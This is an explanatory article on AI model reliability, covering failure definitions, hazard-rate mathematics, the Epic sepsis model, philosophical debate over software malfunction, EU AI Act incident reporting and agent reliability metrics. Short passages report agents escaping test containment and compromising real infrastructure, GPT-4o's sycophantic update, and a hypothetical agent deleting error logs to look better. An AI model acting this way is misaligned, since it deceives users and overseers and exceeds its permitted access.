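# Reliability of AI models over time: how behaviour stays stable, degrades and is judged

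## What reliability means for a learned model

The reliability of an AI model is its ability to perform as required, without failure, for a stated period and under stated conditions. Engineers developed the idea for hardware and later extended it to software. It fits AI models less easily because they learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by programmers. After release, a model's users, their inputs and the software around it keep changing, so a model that does well in accurate tests before release can still perform poorly later.

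One well-documented case is a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis in American hospitals. Sepsis is organ dysfunction caused by a disordered response to infection, and delayed treatment increases the risk of death. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled external evaluations covering more than 920,000 patients and found an AUROC of 0.65. Results at individual hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. At the University of Michigan, the model flagged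 only a third of the patients who had sepsis, and about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

The model was still working as built. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest several reasons for the gap: the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, its developers compared it against non-clinical outcome labels, and it generalised poorly from one hospital to another. Epic's figures applied to its own test sites and its own way of counting sepsis, so the hospitals needed a figure for their own wards.

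A model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a patient's record or a typed question, into an output. Its weights are the numbers that determine the output for a given input, and training is the procedure that sets them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the later stages of training a chat model. The company tunes the model on examples of ideal replies, then has it write replies, rates them, and adjusts the weights to make highly rated replies more likely. A snapshot is a dated version of a model whose weights the provider says will not change. A harness is the software around a model (its standing instructions, memory, tools and the loop that calls it). An agent is a model in a harness that takes a series of actions with tools to complete a task, such as booking a trip or repairing a program.

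### The standard definition and what it leaves open

The engineering definition of reliability comes from ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, an international technical specification. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US standards institute's framework for managing AI risk, adopts the definition for AI and allows the period it covers to include the system's entire lifetime. NIST is now revising the framework.

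The ISO definition can be applied only once someone has specified what "as required" means and what the conditions are. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, therefore hold that a reliability claim is valid only with a definition of failure, an operating envelope and evidence. The operating envelope is the set of users, inputs, tools and conditions the claim covers, including any changes of context and hostile use the system should withstand. The ISO definition does not mention evidence because a system can be reliable without anybody having shown it, but a hospital deciding whether to switch on an alert has only the evidence to judge by.

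A model's measured reliability depends on how failure is defined, and for a sepsis model that means specifying what counts as sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version of Epic's model silently on 198,494 hospital encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, and scored the same predictions against three established definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.94 under a definition based on US hospital quality reporting, 0.89 under the one most common in research, and 0.85 under the one that US health authorities use for surveillance. The number of cases also differed, with 2,366 under the quality-reporting definition and 5,832 under the research definition. On a measure that penalises false alarms more heavily, the model scored highest under the research definition.

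For agents, the definition of failure has to cover more than the final answer. Pan and colleagues include unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and unsafe use of tools, even when the result is correct. They also say that evidence supports a claim only while the conditions stay materially the same, so when a prompt, model, tool or workflow changes, whatever the change affects needs to be tested again.

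### Reliability as a function of time

The mathematics starts from a random quantity T, the amount of use up to the first failure. The reliability function is

R(t) = P(T > t),

the probability that the system gets past t without failing. It starts at 1 and never rises. The hazard rate h(t) is the chance of failing in the next small unit of use, given no failure so far. Formally, h(t) = f(t)/R(t), where f(t) is the probability density of T. Since f(t) is the rate at which R(t) falls, the hazard rate equals the downward slope of the logarithm of R(t), and adding up that slope from 0 to t gives the relation that Hernandez-Orallo, Martinez-Plumed and colleagues, in the reference entry *Reliability*, state for software:

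R(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(x) dx).

If the hazard rate is a constant λ, then R(t) = exp(−λt), and the mean time to failure, the average of T, is 1/λ. For a system that returns to service after each failure, engineers use the mean time between failures instead.

If a model fails on one request in 1,000, and each request is independent of the others, its mean time to failure is 1,000 requests. Its chance of completing 1,000 requests without a failure is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. The exponential formula gives the same figure, as exp(−1). The chance is below half because half of all runs fail by about request 693, while a minority of very long runs raises the mean to 1,000. To have a 99% chance of completing 1,000 requests without a failure, the model could fail on at most about one request in 100,000.

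The assumption of independence matters a great deal here, and learned models often violate it because they tend to fail on particular kinds of input. Suppose that 99% of users never send the kind of request the model gets wrong, while the other 1% see a tenth of their requests fail. The overall failure rate is still one in 1,000, but the 99% get through 1,000 requests without a failure and the 1% almost never get through 100. The hazard rate across the whole group also falls with use, because anyone without a failure after 100 requests almost certainly belongs to the 99%. On a chart, the model would appear to be improving even though its weights had not changed.

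"Time" can be measured in hours or, as Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues note, in calls to an algorithm, miles driven or the length of a conversation. Comparing systems by their number of failures, without dividing by one of these measures, can reverse their ranking. Pan and colleagues reanalysed Californian road tests of self-driving cars from December 2017 to November 2019, counting disengagements, the moments when a car left autonomous mode. Waymo recorded 224 and Zoox 58, but per 1,000 miles Waymo's rate was 0.083 and Zoox's was 0.593, about seven times as high.

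### Neighbouring properties

Accuracy, in the ISO vocabulary that NIST reproduces, is the closeness of results to true or accepted values. It describes a batch of results and doesn't cover how long that accuracy lasts. A forecasting model might be right on 95% of days in a spring trial, while its owner requires 90% in every month of the year. If its accuracy falls to 70% in winter, the model is unreliable despite the trial result. A second model that is right on 91% of days every month is less accurate in spring but meets the requirement.

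Capability is what a system can do at all, and Pan and colleagues class average benchmark accuracy as a measure of it. An agent that completes a booking in nine attempts out of ten has the capability. But if the attempts are independent, it would complete ten in a row only about 35% of the time, and a business that needs all ten bookings made would find it unreliable.

Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances. A camera system that can read number plates only in one well-lit garage may be perfectly reliable there but become unreliable when moved. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system for recommending cancer treatments, as reliable at most locally. After success in the US market, only a fraction of its outputs in South Korea and Denmark matched the best judgement of local clinicians. Durán adds that critics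 have also disputed many of IBM's original claims, so the system's US performance may have been weaker than it appeared.

ISO defines a safe system as one that does not, under defined conditions, lead to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment. An agent that deletes exactly the files each instruction names is reliable, but it is still dangerous if one of those files is the only copy of a patient's record. Conversely, an agent that hands most tasks back to a human may do no harm while completing few tasks. Pan and colleagues would count such a handover as a success where the agent lacks the grounds for a conclusion, so a cautious agent can be either reliable or useless depending on how its owner specified the job.

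### What is peculiar to learned models

A model's weights do not wear out as a pump's parts do. Like any other software, a stored copy will define the same calculation in ten years. Reliability engineers expect a machine's hazard rate to follow a "bathtub curve", which starts high while defects come to light, then becomes low and flat, then rises as parts age. *Ensuring AI's trustworthiness*, a post on the OECD's AI site that gives its authors' own views, applies the curve to AI, with flawed design or training data at the start, unexpected inputs in the middle, and data that have moved beyond what the model learned at the end. The last part of the analogy is loose, because age itself does not affect a fixed model. Any decline comes from changes in the data it meets, which statisticians call dataset shift, and need not follow a schedule. Dutta and colleagues held the weights constant, checked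 performance weekly from March to August 2024, and detected no drift.

A second difficulty is that learned models have no full specification. In ordinary software, a failure is a departure from the requirements, and engineers trace it to a bug, a defect in the program. Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues point out that AI lacks a clear specification and so has many sources of fault that are neither bugs nor hardware errors. Whether to call the result a malfunction is disputed. Developers can write down how they want a model to behave, but this does not ensure that it will. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. The company's published guidelines for model behaviour already discouraged this behaviour, known as sycophancy. But no test in the release process measured it, and the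 existing tests and a trial with a small number of users gave good results. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

Reliability may refer to a model's weights, but more often it refers to the whole system, which can fail even when each part does its job. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model that presents it as current, and a technician who follows it and makes the wrong repair. The weights and the rest of the system can also change separately. During the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, and began restoring the old weights the next day.

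In everyday talk, people usually call a named product reliable, but the product is the least stable of the things they could be describing. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in roughly a year, all under the same name. The Epic Sepsis Model is a more extreme case. Its second version, from 2022, is a different type of model from the first, and hospitals can adjust its weights to their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it at four health systems that had each made this adjustment and found AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. The score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another. In August 2025, 95 organisations were using the second version while more than 100 still ran the first. A doctor who hears that "the Epic model" is unreliable, or that Epic has fixed it, therefore learns little about the model their own hospital uses.

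Whether a retrained model is still the same system is a version of the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship remains the same ship after its owners have replaced every plank. On the strictest view, an artifact stays the same only while its physical make-up does, so every retraining creates a new system. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, considers this too strict to be useful, because retraining is part of the nature of AI systems. Ferrario instead treats two AI systems of the same kind as identical if they perform the same technical function, are judged by the same criteria of trustworthiness, and maintain compatible levels of trustworthiness. A credit-scoring system can therefore remain the same system through monthly retraining, much as its operators already assume.

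The proposal is awkward for discussing reliability. If reliability is among the criteria, a system that loses enough of it no longer counts as the same system, so we can't say that the system "has become unreliable". And if "compatible" just means close enough, five small updates can each be compatible with the previous version while the fifth version is far from the original. For engineering purposes, it is safer to use the narrower unit chosen by Pan and colleagues, who attach a reliability claim to the exact configuration in use. A product is then a series of configurations, and each needs its own evidence.

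Reliability also matters because it can justify believing a model's output, even though nobody can follow every step by which a large model reaches it. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) made this argument for computer simulations and called the position computational reliabilism. It holds that belief in a result is justified if the process that produced it is reliable, even when no human can survey the process. The evidence for reliability comes from four sources: verification and validation, robustness analysis, the history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge. Durán later extended the position to machine learning. On this view, a reliable algorithm has a propensity to produce true outputs most of the time over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not come up. A track record is evidence of that propensity, but weaker evidence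 once retraining has replaced the weights that produced it. A high score is also not enough to justify belief. Durán's example is a 2016 neural network that sorted identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals with an AUROC of 0.954, which he reads, somewhat loosely, as about 95% correct. When its developers retrained it on randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, so the network had evidently found some real pattern in the photographs. Durán still denies that it justifies believing anyone to be a criminal, because criminality depends on law and social circumstances and the network had no connection to accepted knowledge about either, a connection that more photographs of the same sort would not have supplied.

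## When an unwanted output counts as a failure or a malfunction

A failure occurs when the service a system delivers departs from the service it should deliver. A malfunction is narrower and occurs when the system does not fulfil its function, or fulfils it but causes harmful side effects. An output can be unwanted without being either. For example, a chatbot that declines to guess a stranger's diagnosis may annoy the person asking but still be doing its job. An output can also be wrong when the user likes it, as when a chatbot invents a court ruling that pleases the lawyer reading it.

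### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines three words that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A failure is the event at which the delivered service stops being correct. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it, and the resulting error may disappear before it causes a failure.

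Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer inaccurate information about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family, and a legal case followed. The inner workings described here are invented. Suppose the harness looks up the airline's policy pages before the model replies, and one of them is an old page that nobody deleted. The old page is a fault. It has no effect until a customer asks about bereavement fares and the harness copies its text into the model's input, where the text becomes an error. The model uses the text to write a wrong answer, and the chatbot fails when that answer appears on the customer's screen. If a checking program had compared the draft with the current policy and blocked it, the error would not have led to a failure. For the airline's customer service as a whole, the chatbot's failure is a fault, and it leads to a second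 failure if the customer buys a ticket because of the answer and staff then refuse the discount.

The chain from fault to failure is harder to trace if the model produced the fare rule from its weights alone, because no single weight is wrong in the way a line of code can be. Investigators could blame the training data, a rating scheme that rewarded fluent answers, or the decision to release the chatbot without a look-up step. The definition of a fault allows any of these, so two competent investigators may name different faults for the same failure.

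Avižienis and colleagues define failure by what the system is for, not by its written specification. If an output meets the specification but is still unacceptable, the fault is in the specification, and people may notice it only when they see the consequences. Avižienis and colleagues therefore accept that failures can be "subjective and disputable". They also distinguish failures that the system signals from those it does not. A customer can tell that something is wrong when a chatbot crashes, but has no reason to check further when it states the wrong fare. A system is undependable only if its failures are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable, so one wrong fare is weak evidence of whether the chatbot is reliable.

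### The argument that software cannot malfunction

Avižienis and colleagues use "malfunction" as another word for certain failures. Some philosophers of technology use it more strictly. *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) distinguishes dysfunction from misfunction. An object dysfunctions when it is less reliable or less effective at its function than people can justifiably expect of its type, as when a starter motor with missing teeth sometimes fails to start the car. An object misfunctions when it can do its job but normal use has an undesirable and avoidable side effect. The paper's example is a film camera that takes good pictures but may burn the person holding it. A petrol car's exhaust is also undesirable, but it doesn't count as a misfunction as long as no comparable car runs without it.

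Their case against software dysfunction has five steps:

1. Dysfunction is a comparison between one object and others of its type. A cheap dart gun that often misses is not dysfunctional if other guns of the same type miss as often.
2. Every copy of a program has the same design, which fixes what the copy computes.
3. On working hardware, therefore, no copy can perform worse than another.
4. If a damaged disc or an overheated processor spoils the result, the hardware has failed. If a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) spoils it, the problem belongs to the compiler, which is itself software and falls under the same argument.
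5. If every copy does the wrong thing, the designers made a mistake. A program that should multiply x by y but adds them instead is a perfectly good adding program.

"On Malfunctioning Software" concludes that a copy of a program cannot dysfunction, meaning fail to do what it is supposed to do. It reaches much the same conclusion about misfunction, meaning producing unintended and unwanted side effects. In 2008 a patch for the online game EVE Online used the same file name as a file the operating system needed to start up, and several thousand computers would not start. Every copy of the patch behaved this way, so there was no normal copy to compare with a bad one. The paper does allow comparisons between programs, so if one word processor restarts whenever a user performs a certain operation and a comparable one does not, the first misfunctions as a type. But it treats this as a loose use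 of the word, because the cause is again a mistake in the design or specification.

Much of the conclusion follows from the first step. A player whose computer will not start has a problem whether or not another copy works better, and in ordinary speech that would be enough to call the patch faulty. The argument also implies that some designer is to blame for any failure that hardware did not cause.

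de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can’t Software Malfunction?*, reject two assumptions behind the argument. One is that software engineers have complete control over what a machine does. The authors reply that software has become too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably. The other is that software is a self-contained unit. In practice, many people and intermediate processes take part in creating and running it, so performance can get worse without a hardware failure or a design error. Understanding Software's *Publication* (2025), a short notice of the paper, adds that there is generally no single, clear answer to what failed, why it failed and who could have anticipated it.

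Floridi and colleagues could reply, as they do about compilers, that the mistake belongs to whichever other component caused the trouble. This works if some component departs from its own design, but not if two components each do what their makers intended and still cannot work together, because then neither is defective. A defender of the argument could still blame whoever combined them, but would have to assume that this person could have foreseen the result.

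### Behaviour that nobody wrote

The argument of Floridi and colleagues applies to a stored model with little change. All copies of a snapshot have the same weights, so none is worse than the others. Chat models usually choose their words partly by chance, so a single copy may answer a question correctly and then incorrectly, but every copy has the same odds of answering correctly. If developers wanted a truthful model and training produced one that writes whatever people rate highly, the result is like the program that adds when it should multiply. On this view, the sycophantic GPT-4o update was a design error. It would also count as a misfunction in the loose sense, since the previous version did the same job with less flattery.

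But "design error" means much less here than for the adding program, where somebody typed the wrong symbol and somebody else could find and correct it. The developers of a trained model choose the data, the rating method and the structure of the network, but nobody decides how the model will answer a particular question. Calling every bad answer a design error therefore tells us little beyond the fact that the developers made the model. This makes de Haas and Houkes's objection about control stronger for trained models than for ordinary programs. Their point about self-containedness applies to the service around the model, because the same weights can give worse answers under a different system prompt or on a faulty server, as happened to some of Anthropic's users in 2025.

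Floridi and colleagues are right about the stored weights, so in practice nobody can repair a snapshot's bad behaviour by downloading a fresh copy. It makes sense to say that the product people use can malfunction, though there may be no single person or component to blame.

### The designer, the specification and the user

Whether something malfunctions depends on its function, and there are three obvious ways to decide what that is. The first is to ask what the designer intended. This rules out complaints about accidental uses. Floridi and colleagues point out, for example, that a telephone that makes a poor doorstop is not a dysfunctional doorstop. The designer's intention is less helpful for judging a general chatbot, because companies offer chatbots for almost any task that involves text. A tenant who asks one to explain a rental contract is using it for an intended purpose.

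Outsiders can check an output against a written specification, but the specification may omit what matters. The user's purpose is closer to what matters, though harder to establish. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) include that purpose in their definition of an advanced assistant, whose function is to plan and carry out actions for a user in line with the user's expectations. If this were the only standard, a user with absurd or criminal expectations could decide what counts as a failure. Gabriel and colleagues add that assistants must also respond to the competing claims of developers and society.

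Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, find similar problems with three definitions of a working product. "Fit for its intended use" is incomplete because some intended uses are impossible. A product can meet its vendor's claims without solving the problem if the vendor chose an inadequate specification. "Meets stakeholders' expectations" includes ethical concerns well beyond whether the product works.

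The standards can conflict in a single case. The GPT-4o update did well in a small trial with users but broke OpenAI's written guidelines. Anyone writing the failure definition that Pan and colleagues require therefore has to specify the standard before failures are counted.

A system can also perform well at the wrong task. Its effect function is the immediate effect its makers want from it, and its purpose function is the result in the world for which people want that effect. A model that reads chest X-rays has the effect function of labelling images correctly, and its purpose function might be to get sick patients treated sooner. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) describes image classifiers that take shortcuts by relying on non-medical information in the picture. Suppose a hospital uses a portable machine to X-ray patients who are too ill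 to leave their beds, and the machine prints a small mark on each image. A model could score well on that hospital's images just by detecting the mark. It would perform its effect function there, but it would only find patients whom doctors already knew to be very ill, so it probably wouldn't get them treated sooner. At a hospital whose machine prints no mark, its labels would be wrong as well. Ratti and Zuchowski note that people usually discover a shortcut only after the misclassifications begin.

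The first Epic sepsis model had a milder version of this problem. It used antibiotic orders as an input, so part of its score could reflect a suspicion the doctor already had.

### Kinds of failure

Raji and colleagues built their list of failures from news reports and other public records. They started with a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies and kept 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which a technology presented as AI, machine learning or data-driven had caused harm by failing. They sorted the causes into four groups:

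- *Impossible tasks*, either in principle or in practice.
- *Engineering failures*, meaning mistakes of design or implementation and missing safety features.
- *Failures after deployment*, where a system is not robust, succumbs to an attack or interacts with its surroundings in ways nobody anticipated.
- *Communication failures*, where somebody falsifies, overstates or misrepresents what the system can do.

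The first group includes systems that claim to detect criminality from a face, like the network Durán criticises, which no better engineering could rescue.

The collection contains only cases in which something went wrong, so it is evidence of how systems fail but not of how often. Raji and colleagues concluded that deployed AI systems often do not work, but they were judging products of the 2010s, such as Michigan's MIDAS system, which falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud. Their categories still apply better today than that general conclusion does.

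Pan and colleagues sort failures into four levels by where they arise, a scheme that suits agents better. They illustrate it with recent cybersecurity evaluations in which agents got past their containment and affected real systems.

| Level | What fails | In the containment cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical component | The model, data, retrieval or infrastructure | The agent finds a route out |
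| 2. Operational loop | Checks, memory, choice of tools or stopping rules | It carries on past the intended boundary |
| 3. Agentic conduct | Authorisation, honesty, privacy, safety or oversight | It affects real systems without permission |
| 4. Network and governance | Links between agents, incentives or supervision | Weak oversight of the test comes to light |

One incident can thus involve failures at all four levels. The fourth level also covers the easy mistake of assuming that several agents fail independently. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors and their misses are independent, both will miss only 1% of errors. But agents running on the same model tend to fail together, so two such checkers could both miss close to 10%. Raji and colleagues have no equivalent category, partly because they set aside failures of infrastructure and environment. Pan and colleagues have no separate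 level for a vendor who exaggerates.

A failure in any of these groups may be a slip or the result of pursuing the wrong goal. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, treat misalignment, where a system's goals differ from those its developers or users intended, as one kind of malfunction and call the rest "pure malfunctions". If an agent told to free disk space deletes the wrong folder because a tool cut off the end of a file path, that is a pure malfunction. If it deletes the error log because training has taught it that runs without logged errors score better, it is misaligned. In both cases, the owner sees only that some files are missing. A repair may help to tell the two apart. Fixing the tool should stop the first problem, but protecting the log may lead the misaligned agent to hide its errors some other way.

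A misaligned system can behave very consistently, so getting the same result on repeated tests does not rule out misalignment. Solving alignment would not make systems fully reliable either. Stix and colleagues expect that pure malfunctions would still occur occasionally, because it is difficult to ensure beforehand that they will not.

### "Malfunctioning" in the EU AI Act

European law also refers to malfunction. Under the EU's AI Act, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, an AI system's "incident or malfunctioning" counts as a serious incident if it causes, even indirectly, any of four kinds of harm: a death or grave damage to someone's health, severe disruption of critical infrastructure that cannot be reversed, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or major damage to property or the environment. Because the definition covers incidents as well as malfunctions,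 a provider could not avoid reporting a death by arguing, as Floridi and colleagues do, that software never malfunctions.

The Act does not define malfunctioning, but the European Commission's draft guidance gives examples, including misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour, according to Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance*. These examples are close to the engineers' idea of failure and far broader than dysfunction. A fixed model that becomes much less accurate because its patients have changed would seem to count as malfunctioning, even though every copy still computes exactly what it did at release. The provider can recognise a significant drop only if it knows how accurate the model was before.

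The reporting duty in Article 73 covers providers of high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who can get a loan as examples of high-risk uses. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must also investigate, but before informing the authorities it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. For a learned model, that presumably means preserving the weights, prompts and reference data. For AI medical devices, the article requires reports only of breaches of fundamental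 rights, because separate device rules cover deaths and injuries.

The guidance does not appear to be final. The Act required it by 2 August 2025, but the European Commission was still inviting comments on the draft until 7 November of that year. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, the original starting date for Article 73. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, has since changed the Act, and *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reported a delay for high-risk systems. Because Article 73 applies only to providers of those systems, the delay may postpone the reporting duty even if the article's own starting date has not changed.

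Article 55 of the EU AI Act separately requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for such models, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

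### Four disputed outputs

An invented citation is the easiest case. Pan and colleagues cite a report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the government, in which AI had apparently generated references to works that do not exist and a made-up court quotation. They class this mainly as a component failure. It is also an unsignalled failure, since a false reference looks like a real one. Floridi and colleagues would call it a design error, because no copy of the model was worse than any other. The user's purpose still matters, since fictional footnotes are not a failure when a novelist has asked for them. Under the AI Act, a false reference might count as a malfunction, but it would be a serious incident only if it led to one of the harms the Act lists.

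The second case is a correct answer from unsound reasoning. Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes. The same method would turn 26/63, which is about 0.41, into 2/3. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, the unsound reasoning is an error that caused no failure if the user wanted only the number. If the user wanted a mathematics lesson, the explanation was part of the service, so the service failed. Pan and colleagues count it as a reasoning failure either way, which is sensible if the aim is to predict how the model will handle the next fraction. They acknowledge, however, that the steps a model writes down may not be the process that produced its answer. A model could have memorised that 16/64 is 1/4 and attached a bad explanation afterwards. The explanation would still be wrong, but it would be weaker evidence about how the model will answer next time.

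A justified refusal is harder to classify from the outside. Suppose a nurse asks an assistant for a child's dose of a drug without giving the child's weight, which the dose depends on, and the assistant declines to calculate one. The nurse still has no dose, but Pan and colleagues would count the refusal as a success, like a justified handover to a human. Even someone who calls it a failure should prefer it to a guess, and engineers build some systems so that they can fail only by stopping. But if the child's weight was in the record the assistant had open, the refusal was a false alarm and therefore a failure. Someone has to check refusals against the information available at the time, because otherwise a developer could improve a model's failure rate by making it refuse more often.

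The last case is an outdated answer. Someone asks for the current tax-free allowance and receives the previous year's figure. The model's weights are unchanged, and the same reply would have been correct a year earlier. Ratti and Zuchowski discuss a medical equivalent, a model that learned to recognise COVID-19 from symptoms that later became less common as the virus mutated. On the account of Floridi and colleagues, nothing has malfunctioned, since the program still does what it always did. But the user still received a wrong answer, and Avižienis and colleagues can identify a fault even though nothing is broken, because they count omissions as faults. In this case, nobody updated the model or connected it to a current source. Whether the answer counts as a failure can also depend on the operating envelope. If the provider offers the model only for questions about tax years up to a stated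 date, this question falls outside what the provider claims the model can do. If the provider offers it as a guide to current tax rules, the old figure is a failure from the first day the new allowance applies.

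## How reliability is measured

Testers usually run an agent once on each task in a set and report the share it completes. Suppose two agents both complete 90 tasks out of 100. The first fails the same ten tasks every time, while the second has a one-in-ten chance of failing any task each time it tries. The tester cannot distinguish them from a single run. If the tester runs every task five times, the first agent completes 90 tasks on all five runs and never completes the other ten. The second completes only about 59 tasks on all five runs, but almost certainly completes every task at least once.

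An owner would use these agents differently. If the first agent's ten failures share a recognisable feature, such as refunds in a foreign currency, the owner can give those tasks to staff and leave the rest to the agent. The second agent's failures follow no pattern, so someone has to check all its work. However, retrying a failed task usually works with the second agent and never with the first.

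### Success at least once and success every time

Two measures capture the difference. The first, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in k runs of a task. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all k runs succeed. If every run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

If an agent has an 80% chance of succeeding on each independent run, the chance that at least one of five runs succeeds (pass@5) is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%, and the chance that all five succeed (pass^5) is 0.8⁵, or 33%. A company could truthfully advertise the 99.97% figure to customers who need the agent to work every time, though they would get five successes in a row only 33% of the time.

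The choice between pass@k and pass^k depends on whether failed attempts can be discarded. A programmer with a good set of automatic tests can ask for five repairs and keep one that passes, so the relevant measure is pass@5. An airline passenger gets one answer, and nobody filters out the bad ones, so the relevant measure for the airline is pass^k. Pass^k is the reliability function R(t) with runs in place of hours.

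Testers calculate pass@5 (the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds) and pass^5 (the chance that all five succeed) for each task, then average each measure across the benchmark. Agents with the same overall success rate can therefore get different scores. If the rate is 80%, an agent that always completes four fifths of the tasks and never completes the rest scores 80% on both measures. An agent with an 80% chance of completing each task scores 99.97% on pass@5 and 33% on pass^5. Any other agent with the same overall rate scores between these extremes.

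Pass^k can be estimated from a few runs by counting how many of the possible groups of k runs contain only successes. If an agent succeeds in four runs out of five, six of the ten possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. Squaring the observed success rate of 0.8 gives 64%, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average.

### Turning reliability into scores

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) propose a broader way to measure agents. They looked at how aviation, nuclear power, car making and similar industries judge dangerous systems, and found four recurring concerns: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They turned these into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1. They don't claim to measure R(t) itself because, they argue, agents still lack an agreed definition of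 failure, a known mix of tasks and fixed operating conditions.

**Consistency** is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions. For outcomes, the tester runs each of T tasks K times, finds the success rate p̂ₜ for each task, and computes

C_out = (1/T) Σₜ (2p̂ₜ − 1)².

An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five has p̂ = 0.8, so the task scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. Three successes out of five score 0.04. Five successes and five failures both score 1, because the metric measures how consistent the outcomes are, regardless of whether the agent is right. Each outcome is counted only as a success or a failure, so five different wrong answers count as perfectly consistent.

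The score also depends on the number of runs. An agent with an even chance of success on every task ought to score 0, but five runs can never split evenly, and it would average 0.2. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the group's online dashboard, a statistical mistake in early copies of the paper gave a score of 0 to every task whose runs were not unanimous, until four readers pointed it out. Outcome-consistency figures from before the correction are not comparable with current ones.

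Other consistency metrics compare how the agent worked on each run. One measures how similar the mix of actions was, and another how similar their order was. If an agent searches, reads and answers on one run, then reads, searches and answers on the next, the mix is identical, but turning one three-step sequence into the other takes two edits, so the order score is one third. A final metric falls as cost, time and the number of calls vary more between runs.

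**Robustness** is accuracy under altered conditions divided by accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1. An agent that drops from 80% to 72% when the tester rewords its instructions scores 0.9. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness to reworded instructions, faulty tools and changes of format, such as a database that starts writing dates differently. An agent with low accuracy can still score high, since its accuracy may have little room to fall. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports a robustness of 0.98 for that model, a small one from 2024, although it completed only 20.5% of its tasks.

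**Predictability** is whether an agent's stated confidence tells the user when to expect failure. One part is calibration. The tester sorts results into bins by stated confidence, and in each bin b, holding n_b of the N results, compares the mean confidence c̄_b with the actual success rate ȳ_b:

P_cal = 1 − Σ_b (n_b/N) |ȳ_b − c̄_b|.

The sum is called the expected calibration error. Suppose an agent states 90% confidence on 80 tasks and completes 64 of them, and states 50% confidence on another 20 and completes 14. The gaps are 0.1 and 0.2, so the error is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.12. The score is 1 − 0.12 = 0.88.

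A well-calibrated agent's confidence may not help users pick out failures. An agent that states 70% confidence on every task and succeeds 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell which results to check. A second metric, discrimination, measures the chance that a successful task received higher confidence than a failed one. It is an AUROC, like the one for the sepsis model. Rabanser and colleagues base the overall predictability score on the Brier score, which reflects both calibration and discrimination. They average the squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) and subtract the result from 1.

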